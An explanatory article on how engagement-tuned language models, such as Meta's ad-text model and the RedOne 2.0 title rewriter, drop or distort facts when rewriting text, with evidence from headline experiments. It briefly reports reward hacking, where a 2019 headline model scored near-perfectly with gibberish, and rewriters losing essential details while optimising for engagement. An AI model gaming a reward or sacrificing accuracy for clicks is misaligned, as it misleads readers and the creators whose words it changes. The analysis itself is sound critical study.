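# How Language Models Tuned for Engagement Lose Facts When They Rewrite Text

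## What is engagement tuning, and what does a faithful rewrite have to keep?

Engagement tuning means training or prompting a language model (a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time), or selecting among its outputs, so that the text draws more engagement. Engagement means the audience reactions that a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. A common measure is the click-through rate, the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times it appeared on someone's screen. The model usually starts from a source text, which may be a title, a post or a whole article, and rewrites it or writes a headline for it. The result may be livelier than the source but omit an important detail.

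Such rewriting already happens in several places. *RedOne 2.0* (2025) describes a live service on a large social network that rewrites creators' titles before publication to make them more engaging. The platform suggests the new title to the creator or, for part of the traffic, uses it directly. Since November 2023, Meta has offered Facebook advertisers a tool that writes variations on their ad text. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

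News headlines are a less clear case. In April 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* reported that Google had tested model-written headlines in its search results and adopted them in Discover, its personalised feed for phones. In one search result, "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google said the search experiment aimed to match titles more closely to what people had typed. It also wanted people to "find and visit" pages, but that is not the same as tuning a model on clicks. A fact lost in one of these headlines is therefore evidence about machine rewriting in general, and only perhaps about engagement tuning.

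### Three ways to tune a rewrite

The easiest way to get more engaging text from a model is to ask for it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. An instruction such as "Make this title more engaging" doesn't change the model itself, so the result depends on what the model already associates with engaging titles.

Training on audience data goes further, because it alters the model. A long first round of training on general text sets the billions of adjustable numbers in a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round that adjusts them for a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Meta trained the model behind its first ad tool this way, according to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, later joined by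 human contractors, rewrote existing ads under instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question", and the ad model learned to imitate the results. Those examples included no data on what Facebook users had clicked on.

Reinforcement learning can bring that information in. The model writes a draft, a scoring program gives the draft a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Waiting for real clicks on every draft would take far too long, so Meta's team first trained a second model, a reward model, to stand in for the audience. They had records of ads for which advertisers had tried several texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. From these they made pairs and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one. The reward model learned to score texts so that the difference between two scores predicts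 which text wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two texts. The team also tried predicting click-through rates directly, but the resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts, which is the job that matters here. The ad-writing model then trained to maximise, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

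where $x$ is the advertiser's text and $y$ the rewrite. The first term is the predicted appeal of the rewrite. KL measures how far the model has drifted from the version it started as, and the last term is a penalty on long ads, towards which the model otherwise tended; $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the weight of each. No term directly measures whether $y$ agrees with $x$. The drift penalty gives some protection, but only as much as the starting model's own habits provide.

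Jiang and colleagues compared the imitation model with the click-trained one in an A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions to randomly chosen groups. Over ten weeks in 2024, about 35,000 advertisers received one model or the other, and click-through rates were 6.7% higher for those with the click-trained model.

Preference tuning similarly uses pairs of outputs to train a model to favour the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, does this without a separate reward model. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) applies preference tuning to product ads. The generated text succeeds if it gets a higher click-through rate in live testing than the text a person wrote for the same item.

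A learned reward is only an estimate of what an audience likes, and a model can exploit its errors. In *Clickbait?* (2019), an early attempt to use reinforcement learning to write catchy headlines, Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a scorer to distinguish Chinese headlines that drew many comments from plainer ones written by a summarisation program. The scorer agreed with human judges on about 65% of test headlines. A model trained to maximise its score produced, in translation, "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", which scored 0.99996 out of 1. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. A fluent headline with a missing fact is harder to spot than gibberish.

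The remaining method is to write several drafts and keep the best, judged by a predicted score or by actual clicks. Meta's tool lets an advertiser run up to five variations of an ad, and the delivery system favours those that perform best. This selection needs no training, but it shifts what readers see towards whatever gets clicked. It also combines easily with the other methods. Meta applies it to the output of a model trained first on instructed rewrites and then on clicks.

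### The two demands of faithfulness

A faithful rewrite adds nothing that the source text fails to support, and it keeps what is essential.

Research on automatic summaries has focused on the first of these demands. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. The error is intrinsic if the summary garbles material from the document, and extrinsic if it adds something from outside it. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document don't count as hallucinations. When they had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, more than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

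Those models date from 2020, and far better ones have replaced them. But they had been trained to imitate the sentences journalists use to introduce their articles, not tuned for clicks, and they still invented things. So a false detail in an engagement-tuned title doesn't by itself prove that the tuning caused it.

There is some disagreement about whether a rewrite may add true facts that are missing from the source. One of the 2020 models correctly dated an election to 2016 although the article gave no year, and Maynez and colleagues accepted such background knowledge in a summary. For a rewritten title, it seems safer to allow no additions, since the person whose name appears beside it has to answer for a claim they never made.

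The definition of hallucination doesn't cover the second demand. Under that definition, "An election took place" would pass as a summary of almost any election report. For this reason, *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores summaries separately for "faithfulness", meaning freedom from factual errors, and "completeness", which depends on how many of the document's key facts the summary covers. A key fact is a short statement of one essential piece of information. On English documents, the 2024 models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B scored almost the same for freedom from errors (89% and 87%), but 53% and 37% for completeness. A title can fail in either respect, so a faithful rewrite has to be both free of errors and complete.

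### Four kinds of departure

Take an invented title, "Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 may contain almonds". A rewrite can depart from it in four ways.

| Departure | Rewrite | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Check your fridge for Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217" | The almonds are gone |
| Generalisation | "Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 may contain an allergen" | "Almonds" became a broader term |
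| Exaggeration | "Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 is full of almonds" | A possibility became a certainty, and a large one |
| Fabrication | "Almonds in Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 put child in hospital" | The source has no child and no hospital |

Exaggeration and fabrication violate the first demand, because the source text does not support the new claim. Omission and generalisation are harder to catch. The table's rewrites for both are true, so a checker that looks only for unsupported statements would pass them. Omitting or generalising a detail violates the second demand only if the detail was essential; otherwise it is ordinary editing.

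Actual rewrites often mix the four, as when the *RedOne 2.0* model turned a warning about buying the wrong transport card for Osaka and Kyoto into general advice for a Kansai trip. Omission can also produce exaggeration. The experimental study *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* counts a headline as exaggerated if it overstates a finding through "a lack of qualifying information", even without dramatic words. "Larkmoor oat milk contains almonds" is shorter than the original and adds no detail, but it implies that every carton the company has sold contains almonds.

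### What a title may leave out

The article under the oat milk title might include the shops that stocked the carton, the packing date, the cause of the mix-up and how to get a refund. A title without any of that is still faithful. Xu and colleagues point out that a summary is meant to contain most of an article's important information, while a headline doesn't have to. A headline is usually meant to convey the main idea, so that people can choose what to read from many items.

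Which facts a faithful rewrite has to keep depends on what the reader needs in order to decide or act. Someone with a nut allergy and a carton in the fridge needs the brand, the lot number and the mention of almonds. A supermarket buyer following the company's troubles could manage with less. The categories that Min and colleagues use for key facts vary in a similar way. They include the main topic and immediate impact for a news report, and the price, time and location for a conversation about a booking.

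Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, ran into this problem while labelling 3,500 Spanish-language news tweets as clickbait or not. One headline reported that a golfer had tested positive for coronavirus at a PGA Tour tournament, without naming the golfer. It dated from June 2020 and concerned the first such case, so they judged that the positive test was itself the news. Another reported that a Real Madrid player had tested positive before a match against Inter. By then, in November, matches went ahead regardless, and what readers wanted to know was which player would be missing. The two headlines omit the same kind of detail, and only the second omits something essential. A third, about an NBA game postponed over a positive case, they found impossible to settle, because the answer depended on how closely the reader follows the NBA. (They gave it the benefit of the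 doubt.)

Consumer law has a more formal version of the same test. Under Article 7 of the European Union's rules on *Unfair Commercial Practices*, a trader misleads by omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision to buy, if the omission is likely to change that decision. The test takes account of context and of "the limitations of the communication medium", so a short advertisement need not include everything. The United Kingdom's 2024 Act keeps the core of this test in its part on *Consumer rights and disputes*. The question of what a person needs in order to choose also applies reasonably well to news and holiday tips, though neither law was written for them.

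Rules for publishers focus more on the first demand. The British press's Editors' Code (2026) forbids "headlines not supported by the text", and Google's *Discover content policies* forbid previews that promise details the content does not deliver. A vague headline could comply with both. Google's advice to publishers does address the second demand. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update* reported that in February 2026 Google split one recommendation into two, one to "capture the essence of the content" and the other to avoid clickbait.

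### Clickbait and merely attractive wording

Clickbait is wording that wins clicks by withholding, exaggerating or misrepresenting what the content says. Scholars disagree on its boundaries. Mordecki and colleagues reserve the word for headlines that create a curiosity gap by deliberately leaving out information that the reader has to click to learn. By their definition, a lurid headline that gives the whole story is sensational but not clickbait. Other researchers include exaggeration. In *Click It or Leave It*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) also report a distinction between information bait, which exploits curiosity, and rage bait, which provokes outrage.

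Clickbait can be true and can deliver what it promises. One headline in the Spanish collection invited readers to find out the day's price of Argentina's unofficial dollar. The article gave the price, 145 pesos, which would have fitted easily in the headline.

The devices a headline uses are a poor guide to whether it gives readers the facts. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) lists open questions, numbered lists, hyperbole and direct address among the usual clickbait tactics, and notes that legitimate headlines more often supply names, dates and facts. But "Allergic to almonds? Check your fridge for Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217" uses a question, a command and direct address, and still tells allergic readers everything they need to know. "You won't believe what's in this oat milk" leaves out the allergen, the brand and the lot number, and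 Google's *Clickbait ads* policy bans that sort of phrase from advertisements. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, assume that clickbait differs from legitimate appeal in degree, not kind. They treat partial disclosure as acceptable when it preserves the core claim, and withholding essential facts as unacceptable.

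That view fits engagement tuning, which can move a headline along the scale in small steps, but it doesn't make the line arbitrary. With a precise definition, the three annotators of the Spanish tweets had an agreement score of 0.825, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 to 0.73 in earlier work. However, two of the three had helped write the definition.

A rewrite can also be unfaithful without being clickbait. "Some plant-based drinks carry allergy risks" omits the brand, the lot and the almonds, but it isn't enticing. A clickbait detector would probably not flag it, and the reader with the carton in the fridge would scroll past.

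## What did one social platform's title rewriter gain and lose?

Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, is a Chinese social network often compared to Instagram. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of fortune-telling with chatbots, reports that the platform has over 300 million monthly users, more than 100 million of whom create posts. Probably few of the people who post are professional headline writers.

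In November 2025 the company's language-processing team released *RedOne 2.0*, the social-network model that produced the transport-card title in the previous section. The team had used it to rewrite titles on a live platform, which they don't name but is presumably their own. They published the results of a large online test, along with two rewritten titles they considered successes and one they considered a failure.

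### A model for 75 tasks

Title rewriting was a late addition. *RedOne* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had described the model's predecessor four months earlier and did not list title rewriting among its tasks. Those tasks included choosing hashtags, sorting posts by topic and translating informal comments, and the predecessor's live tests covered harmful content and search.

The new model starts from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models with openly available weights, and goes through three further stages of training. The first, which the team calls exploratory learning, is reinforcement learning on about 750,000 social-network examples from 75 tasks, plus 50,000 general ones. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with those of the other 15:

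$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the 16 rewards vary. Training makes answer $i$ more likely if $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the second stage, targeted fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to tasks it still does badly. It trains on 1.7 million social-network examples and 100,000 general ones. To keep the model from losing old skills as it learned the new material, the model from the first stage wrote eight answers to each general prompt, and a second model chose the best. The last stage, refinement learning, uses reinforcement learning again, on about 400,000 mostly difficult examples.

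*RedOne 2.0* lists four types of reward, each for a different type of task:

- Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to a stored correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
- A metric-based reward scores open-ended answers, such as translations, usually by their similarity to a reference answer.
- A sandbox reward runs the computer code that the model has written and checks the result.
- A pattern reward checks whether the answer follows the stated instructions, for example about format.

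None of these counts clicks, comments or shares.

The training worked well by the team's own measures. The smaller of the two main versions scored 67.57 on a benchmark of eight social-network tasks, up from 51.81 for the Qwen model it started from, and its general abilities also improved slightly. The eight tasks include reading comprehension and writing search queries, but not rewriting titles. The only evidence on title rewriting is the live test and the three published examples.

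### What the live test measured

The service is meant to preserve the creator's meaning "while optimizing for engagement". Creators can refuse its suggestions, but the platform used some titles directly, so the team could compare how they and the originals performed. The test lasted several weeks and covered millions of posts.

| Measure | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Advertiser value | +0.43% |
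| Share of vague titles | −11.9% |
| Share of practical titles | +7.1% |
| Share of authentic titles | +12.9% |
| Share of interactive titles | +25.8% |

These are relative changes, and the team doesn't give the starting levels. A rise of 25.8% could mean that interactive titles went from about 4 in 100 to 5 in 100, or from about 40 to 50.

Advertiser value was the main business measure. The team describes it as the value that advertisers receive through the quality and engagement of the audience, but gives no formula. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video ads on TikTok, defines a measure of the same name as the number of conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants) multiplied by the amount the advertiser bid for each. If Xiaohongshu's measure is similar, the title of an ordinary post would affect it only indirectly. A better title might bring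 in a reader who stays longer, sees an advertisement and eventually buys something.

This makes a small effect unsurprising. *LASER* (2026), which describes a system for predicting which ads Xiaohongshu's users will click on, treats a sustained 0.5% gain in advertiser value as a significant improvement on that platform and reports a 2.36% gain from its own system. The title rewriter's 0.43% gain is slightly below that threshold. The team calls it statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. It seems a respectable result for a change to the titles of posts rather than to the ads themselves.

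The team did not publish a click-through rate for the rewritten posts or a count of their comments and shares, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the service increased engagement, which is what it optimises for. The closest measure is the rise in interactive titles, but that reflects what reviewers thought of the wording. The team infers that the model has learned phrasing that encourages people to comment and share. This is plausible, but a count of the comments would have been better evidence.

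The other three quality measures also come from human review. The team doesn't define the categories or say how many people judged how many titles. As described, all four measures concern whether the title itself is vague, practical, authentic or interactive, and none involves comparing the rewrite with its source text. A title can sound like somebody's real experience and still misstate it. A reviewer would probably find "I bought the wrong card in Kyoto" authentic even if the creator had bought it in Tokyo.

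### The lost transport card

In the failed example, the original title was "Don't buy the wrong transportation card for Osaka and Kyoto!" in the team's English version. The creator added that this was a lesson learned the hard way. RedOne 2.0 rewrote it as "Avoid these pitfalls for your Kansai trip, check out the guide now."

The worst omission from the new title is the card, which was the subject of the post. A traveller deciding which card to buy would have recognised the original title as relevant, but the pitfalls in the new one could include a badly located hotel or a temple that closes on Mondays. The new title also omits the creator's admission of having bought the wrong card, which gave readers some reason to trust the advice.

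The change of place matters less. Kansai, the region that contains Osaka and Kyoto, is less specific, but someone planning to visit either city would probably still see that the title applies to their trip.

The new title also leads readers to expect several pitfalls and a guide, while the original mentions only one mistake. The post may have contained a guide, but the team did not print it, so we can't check. If it only told the story of one badly chosen card, readers who clicked for help planning a trip would be disappointed.

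The original title doesn't identify the wrong card, and by a strict definition that curiosity gap might already make it clickbait. But readers can still tell what they will learn if they click, whereas the rewrite leaves out the subject too.

Before its social-network training, the base model rewrote the same title as "A guide to Japanese transportation cards—stop making these mistakes!" This keeps the card and some of the warning, but it introduces a guide, loses the personal experience and widens the place from two cities to all of Japan. Someone going to Tokyo could click on it and find nothing useful. RedOne 2.0 stayed closer to the source text on the place, but the base model's version is still better, because a traveller to Osaka who needs a card would know to open it.

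### What the successful titles lost

The team presents two other rewrites as good cases, praising their vivid and engaging wording. Both lose details too.

One source title was "Beijing wedding photo recommendations: 17 lawn wedding photo outdoor spots." The base model wrote "Dreamy lawn wedding photos, capturing the most beautiful moments", which would fit almost any wedding album. RedOne 2.0 wrote "Escape the studio! 17 stunning lawns capture cinematic-level wedding photos." This is livelier and more informative, since it keeps the number and makes clear that the post is about places. But it leaves out Beijing, which is arguably the most useful fact in a list of locations, because a couple in Guangzhou has little use for lawns in Beijing. A cover picture or a tag might supply the city.

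By this reading, RedOne 2.0 lost more detail about location in the good case than in the bad one. It removed Beijing from the wedding title altogether, while in the bad case it only widened Osaka and Kyoto to a region. The team apparently judged the wedding title a success because it kept the original subject.

The remaining title was about the plum rains, the damp weeks of early summer in parts of East Asia. The source text mentioned "a great helper for dehumidification and mold prevention". The base model kept the dehumidification and the season but not the mould. RedOne 2.0 wrote "Say goodbye to 'steamy' homes! Rescue your plum rain season." It also left out the mould, and readers must infer dehumidification from the word "steamy". If the missing "helper" was a product, as seems likely, readers can no longer tell that the post recommends one.

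| Detail in the source title | Base model | RedOne 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport card | Kept | Dropped |
| Buying the wrong one | Became "these mistakes" | Became "these pitfalls" |
| Osaka and Kyoto | Widened to Japan | Widened to Kansai |
| A lesson learned the hard way | Dropped | Dropped |
| Wedding photos on lawns | Kept | Kept |
| 17 places | Dropped | Kept |
| Beijing | Dropped | Dropped |
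| Plum rain season | Kept | Kept |
| Removing damp | Kept | Implied by "steamy" |
| Preventing mould | Dropped | Dropped |

The base model loses nearly as much as RedOne 2.0, and several of the losses are the same. The only details that RedOne 2.0 alone lost were the transport card and, to a lesser extent, the dehumidification. It also kept the number of lawns, which the base model dropped. It would be hard to argue from these three titles that the social-network training made the model less faithful overall.

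The team also chose these examples itself, so they can't show how often either model loses something, and the team gives no failure rate. The published results are compatible with one rewrite in a hundred losing its subject, which would be 10,000 for every million titles, or with one in a million, which would barely matter. The two successes also lost details, which is somewhat worrying because the team presumably chose them to show the model at its best. But it chose them for style, and a larger sample checked for facts might look better or worse.

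### Fewer vague titles, but a vague failure

Although the transport-card rewrite is vague, the share of vague titles fell by 11.9% overall. The published figure is a net change, which combines vague titles that the model made specific with specific titles that it made vague.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 original titles are vague. If the model fixes 24 of them and makes no clear title vague, 176 vague titles remain, a fall of 12%. If it fixes 74 but makes 50 clear titles vague, the number of vague titles also falls to 176, even though 50 creators now have worse titles.

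A title like "My weekend" has little information to lose, so almost any rewrite that adds detail from the post will help. (It isn't clear from the team's description whether the service reads the whole post or only the title.) Rewriting helps much less when the title already names the product, the place and the danger. Separate results for titles that were already specific would therefore be useful, but the team reports only the total.

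The reviewers may also have missed some of the harm. A person who sees only "Avoid these pitfalls for your Kansai trip" might reasonably mark it as practical because it names a region, offers a guide and addresses the reader. The missing card is obvious only when the rewrite is compared with the original title.

### Did engagement tuning cause it?

The team's explanation is that the model "can sometimes over optimize at the expense of essential details". They did not run an experiment to test this, and the published account of the training doesn't show whether it is correct.

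Meta's ad-writing model was trained with a reward model based on click-through rates, so its training clearly encouraged clicks. But the RedOne 2.0 paper does not explain how its model learned to rewrite titles, or whether title rewriting was one of the 75 tasks. The pressure for engagement might have come entirely from the prompt, since a capable model will usually write a livelier title when asked.

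It might also have come from examples. If the training data included titles from popular posts as reference answers, rewarding the model for resembling them would teach it their style without measuring clicks. Or the team may have used an unpublished reward. They say the last training stage used "SNS-centric signals" (SNS stands for social networking services), but don't specify them beyond the four general types.

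If the team did train title rewriting with one of those four types, the reward may have done little to protect facts. The pattern reward is the share of stated conditions that an answer meets. Given the conditions "address the reader" and "include a call to action", the Kansai title would receive the full reward without mentioning the card. A reward for similarity to a reference title would favor keeping the card only if the reference mentioned it. Comparing 16 drafts with one another wouldn't help if all 16 left the card out, because no draft could score higher for keeping it.

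A more ordinary explanation is that language models often change meaning when they revise text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had a model revise essays that people wrote in 2021, using human feedback on each essay as instructions. The revisions changed the content and meaning considerably, although the feedback had nothing to do with winning clicks. The wedding title also fits this explanation, because the base model removed both Beijing and the number 17 before any of the Xiaohongshu training. However, its prompt may also have asked for an engaging title.

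An inability to notice missing terms seems a less likely cause. The conference version of *RedOne 2.0*, published in July 2026, includes an example in which the model judges whether a post is relevant to a search for "Mugwort origin". The post asks how to get to Qichun to buy mugwort. The model scores it 0, partly because it lacks the "core limiting term", origin. So the model can notice a missing key term when the task requires it. This is only one example, from a different task, but it suggests that the title rewriter lacked a strong reason to check rather than the ability.

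A fairly simple experiment would show whether the training or the prompt causes the losses. The team could have the base model and the model from each training stage rewrite the same few thousand titles, once with a request for engaging wording and once with a request for plain wording, and have people record which details disappear. If the losses grew with training even when the prompt asked for plain wording, the training would be the likely cause, but if they appeared only when the prompt asked for engaging wording, the likely cause would be the prompt.

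The team published a breakdown of how the training stages affected benchmark scores, but not one for titles. Fine-tuning alone raised the smaller model's score on social-network tasks from 51.81 to 61.10 but lowered its general score from 69.80 to 63.65. Putting reinforcement learning before fine-tuning avoided that loss.

### The call for faithfulness constraints

The November 2025 version of *RedOne 2.0* ends its discussion of the failure by proposing that future work "reinforce faithfulness constraints while preserving expressiveness". A faithfulness constraint could be a rule that blocks a rewrite with a missing fact, or a part of the reward that penalises one. Preserving expressiveness is the difficult part, since a service could be perfectly faithful by always returning the creator's own title, but it would then serve no purpose.

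The 2026 version repeats the online results and the three titles. Its call for "stronger faithfulness constraints" no longer mentions expressiveness. A new limitations section describes the rewards as "imperfect proxies for user satisfaction" that may miss things such as subtle humour, cultural appropriateness and long-term engagement, but it doesn't list lost facts. The team also reports two more live uses of the model, both in customer service, but no failure rate for titles and no trial of the constraints they recommend.

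## Do readers click more on vague or exaggerated wording?

Requiring a title rewriter to keep the transport card would be easy to accept if it didn't reduce engagement. Whether it does depends on how readers react to wording, and most of the evidence comes from headlines that people wrote. This evidence suggests that leaving out detail can attract a few extra clicks, but loses clicks once a headline is vague enough.

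### The Upworthy archive

Much of this evidence comes from one website, the American publisher Upworthy, which ran an A/B test for every article. In a typical test, each visitor saw a link to the story with one of several "packages" of headline and image, chosen at random. All the packages led to the same story, so a difference in clicks can't be due to the subject. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 of these tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The records run from January 2013 to April 2015 and cover about 538 million displays and 8.2 million clicks.

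The Upworthy archive is a biased sample, however. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and they tested the ones they expected to do best. They did not use a control group, such as a plain summary of the article. Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues (2021), in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*, call the archive "by definition a clickbait dataset". Its tests mostly compare one attempt to win clicks with another, so they are weaker evidence of how either would have done against a sober headline. The readers were also already on Upworthy's site, so they presumably had some taste for its style. Researchers have since trained language models on the archive, so these biases matter beyond the study of human readers.

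In their *Author Correction* (2024), Matias and colleagues reported that 7,004 tests, or 22%, probably did not assign headlines at random. They suspect that for several months a web cache served everybody the same package for a while before switching to the next. Matias (2024) reports that the teams who had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

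### Negative words

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of the tests, covering 53,699 headlines. They counted positive and negative words with a standard word list and estimated how the counts affected clicks among headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or about three extra clicks for every 10,000 displays.

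Words associated with sadness raised clicks, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Words associated with fear lowered clicks, contrary to the team's prediction.

Robertson and colleagues did not compare the headlines with the articles, so their result doesn't show that exaggeration attracts clicks. "Contaminated" is negative but may be accurate in a headline about oat milk with almonds in it, while "miracle milk" is a positive exaggeration. The result suggests only that tuning a model for clicks would slightly favor negative wording, whether or not the source supports it.

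In one of their examples, Upworthy tested several headlines for a story about a child's reaction to some cartoons. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" had a click-through rate of 0.83%. "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" (the typo is Upworthy's) reached 1.10%, although it leaves out the cartoons and the fact that "she" is a child.

### How much detail is too much?

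*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) tested whether vague headlines get more clicks in general. It scored each headline for concreteness, which is how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to. A headline's score is the average of its words' scores, leaving out common words such as "the". The word scores come from human ratings of about 40,000 English words and phrases, in which "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. When 176 people rated 320 of the headlines themselves, their ratings agreed moderately well with the computed scores (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect).

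The analysis covered 8,977 tests in which the image stayed the same and only the headline varied. The effect of extra concreteness turned out to depend on how concrete the headlines in the test already were:

$$\text{effect} = 0.168 - 0.058\,m$$

Here $m$ is the average concreteness of the headlines in the test. The effect is the change in the log-odds of a click when one headline becomes two standard deviations more concrete. For changes this small, it is close to the relative change in clicks. The effect is positive when $m$ is below about 2.9 and negative when $m$ is above it.

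In tests with the vaguest headlines, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. In tests with the most concrete headlines, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. Even in this extreme case, the vaguer headline gains about one click per 1,000 displays. At the average concreteness of 3.08, the model predicts only about 1% fewer clicks for the more concrete headline.

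Making a very specific headline somewhat vaguer therefore attracts more clicks, but each further cut in detail gains less, and eventually the cuts reduce clicks. Headlines were concrete enough for extra detail to reduce clicks significantly in 50.9% of Upworthy's tests, and vague enough for it to help in only 8.7%. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias concede that Upworthy's audience may have been unusually fond of vague headlines.

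A model tuned on such readers would be rewarded for adding detail to a title like "My weekend" and for removing detail from a title that names the product, the place and the danger. Xiaohongshu's results look a little like this, since vague titles became rarer overall while a precise warning lost its subject. But nobody has published a test of the curve on that platform.

A title can also be concrete without being faithful. The scoring method gives every recognised place name a 5, so "Kansai" scores as high as "Osaka", and it ignores numbers, including the lot number of a recalled carton. Adding an invented hospital would probably raise the score. The curve limits how much detail a writer seeking clicks should include, but it doesn't determine which details to cut. A title could reach the most clickable level of concreteness by leaving out the shop and keeping the almonds.

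### Results that conflict

Before this study, experiments on curiosity headlines had disagreed. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine laboratory and field results. Curiosity headlines did worse than summaries in three, better in two, and showed no clear difference or mixed results in four. *The curiosity effect* (Scacco and Muddiman, 2019), one of the less favourable studies, found that readers of nine local newspaper websites tended to choose summary headlines.

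The curve could reconcile the earlier studies. Adding detail should increase clicks in experiments that start with very vague headlines and reduce them in experiments that start with very specific ones. This explanation is plausible, but most of the studies only sorted headlines into two kinds, so it remains a guess about what happened in each. Some of the disagreement may have other causes, such as small samples or asking people what they would read instead of recording what they clicked.

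*Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026) independently supports the idea that curiosity peaks when people have some of the information but not all of it. Participants took a short test on each chapter of an article, then decided whether to read that chapter. Those who learned that they had got a third of the answers right were more likely to read it than people who received no score.

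In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) tested which of the factors that psychology and industry advice suggest make a headline engaging affected clicks on Upworthy headlines. Together, the factors did affect clicks, but the earlier research and advice didn't always predict whether a given factor would increase or reduce them.

### Simple wording

Some wording can attract clicks without losing any facts. Shulman and colleagues (2024) found in *Reading dies in complexity* that readers prefer headlines with common words, an informal style and easy sentences. The evidence comes from more than 30,000 field experiments at the Washington Post and Upworthy, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Readers prefer simpler headlines unless they are journalists*. The researchers also ran a survey experiment in which 524 people chose among ten headlines, and the odds of picking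 a simple version were 2.83 times those of picking a complex one.

A headline can be simple without being short. The Journalist's Resource reports that headline length in characters had no association with clicks in this research, and that longer headlines did better at Upworthy. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that longer headlines did better, as did those with words such as "she" and "they". Such a pronoun can create a curiosity gap if it replaces a name, but it can just as well refer to a name already given in the headline.

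In the best-known example from the Post, the winning headline was plainer but also withheld more, so the example can't show which difference drew the clicks. The losing headline, "Are Meghan and Harry spilling royal tea to Oprah? Don't bet on it," answers its own question. The winner began "Meghan and Harry are talking to Oprah" and then offered to explain why the couple ought to hold back, which creates a curiosity gap. Such differences may average out across thousands of tests. Still, this research suggests that more people would click if "potentially allergenic constituents" became "almonds", and the reader would lose nothing.

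### The same style at different outlets

*How-to Present News on Social Media* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the audience matters a great deal. The study compared the headlines of eight outlets in 2018 with the tweets the outlets wrote to share the same articles. The researchers could not assign tweets at random, so they used matching. One program labelled each headline and tweet as clickbait or not, based on its style. Another used the article's text to estimate how likely the outlet was to give it a clickbait tweet. The researchers then compared each clickbait tweet with five plain ones from the same outlet whose articles had similar estimates.

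For articles with plain headlines, a clickbait tweet made this much difference on average:

| Outlet | Retweets | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +32 | +70 |
| The Economist | +7 | +8 |
| Fox News | +15 | +88 |
| HuffPost | +5 | +27 |
| ClickHole | −17 | −94 |

The matching failed for the other three outlets. ClickHole is a satirical site that parodies clickbait, so its loss may not tell us much about ordinary news. But the effect also reversed within outlets. At Fox News, clickbait tweets seemed to reduce engagement for politics and for entertainment when the team analysed those sections separately, despite the overall gain.

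Park and colleagues also looked at how much a tweet's meaning differed from the headline's. At the New York Times, the tweets that differed most got 92 more likes than near copies of the headline, while at Fox News they got 226 fewer. This doesn't measure lost accuracy, because a tweet can differ from the headline by quoting another part of the article. But the results show that departing from a source text can gain likes with one audience and lose them with another.

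This evidence is weaker than Upworthy's. Matching tweets by article text can't remove every other difference between them, such as the picture. The evidence also concerns likes and retweets, which are public, rather than clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people may share things to help their reputation or group, but click on something else in private.

### After the click

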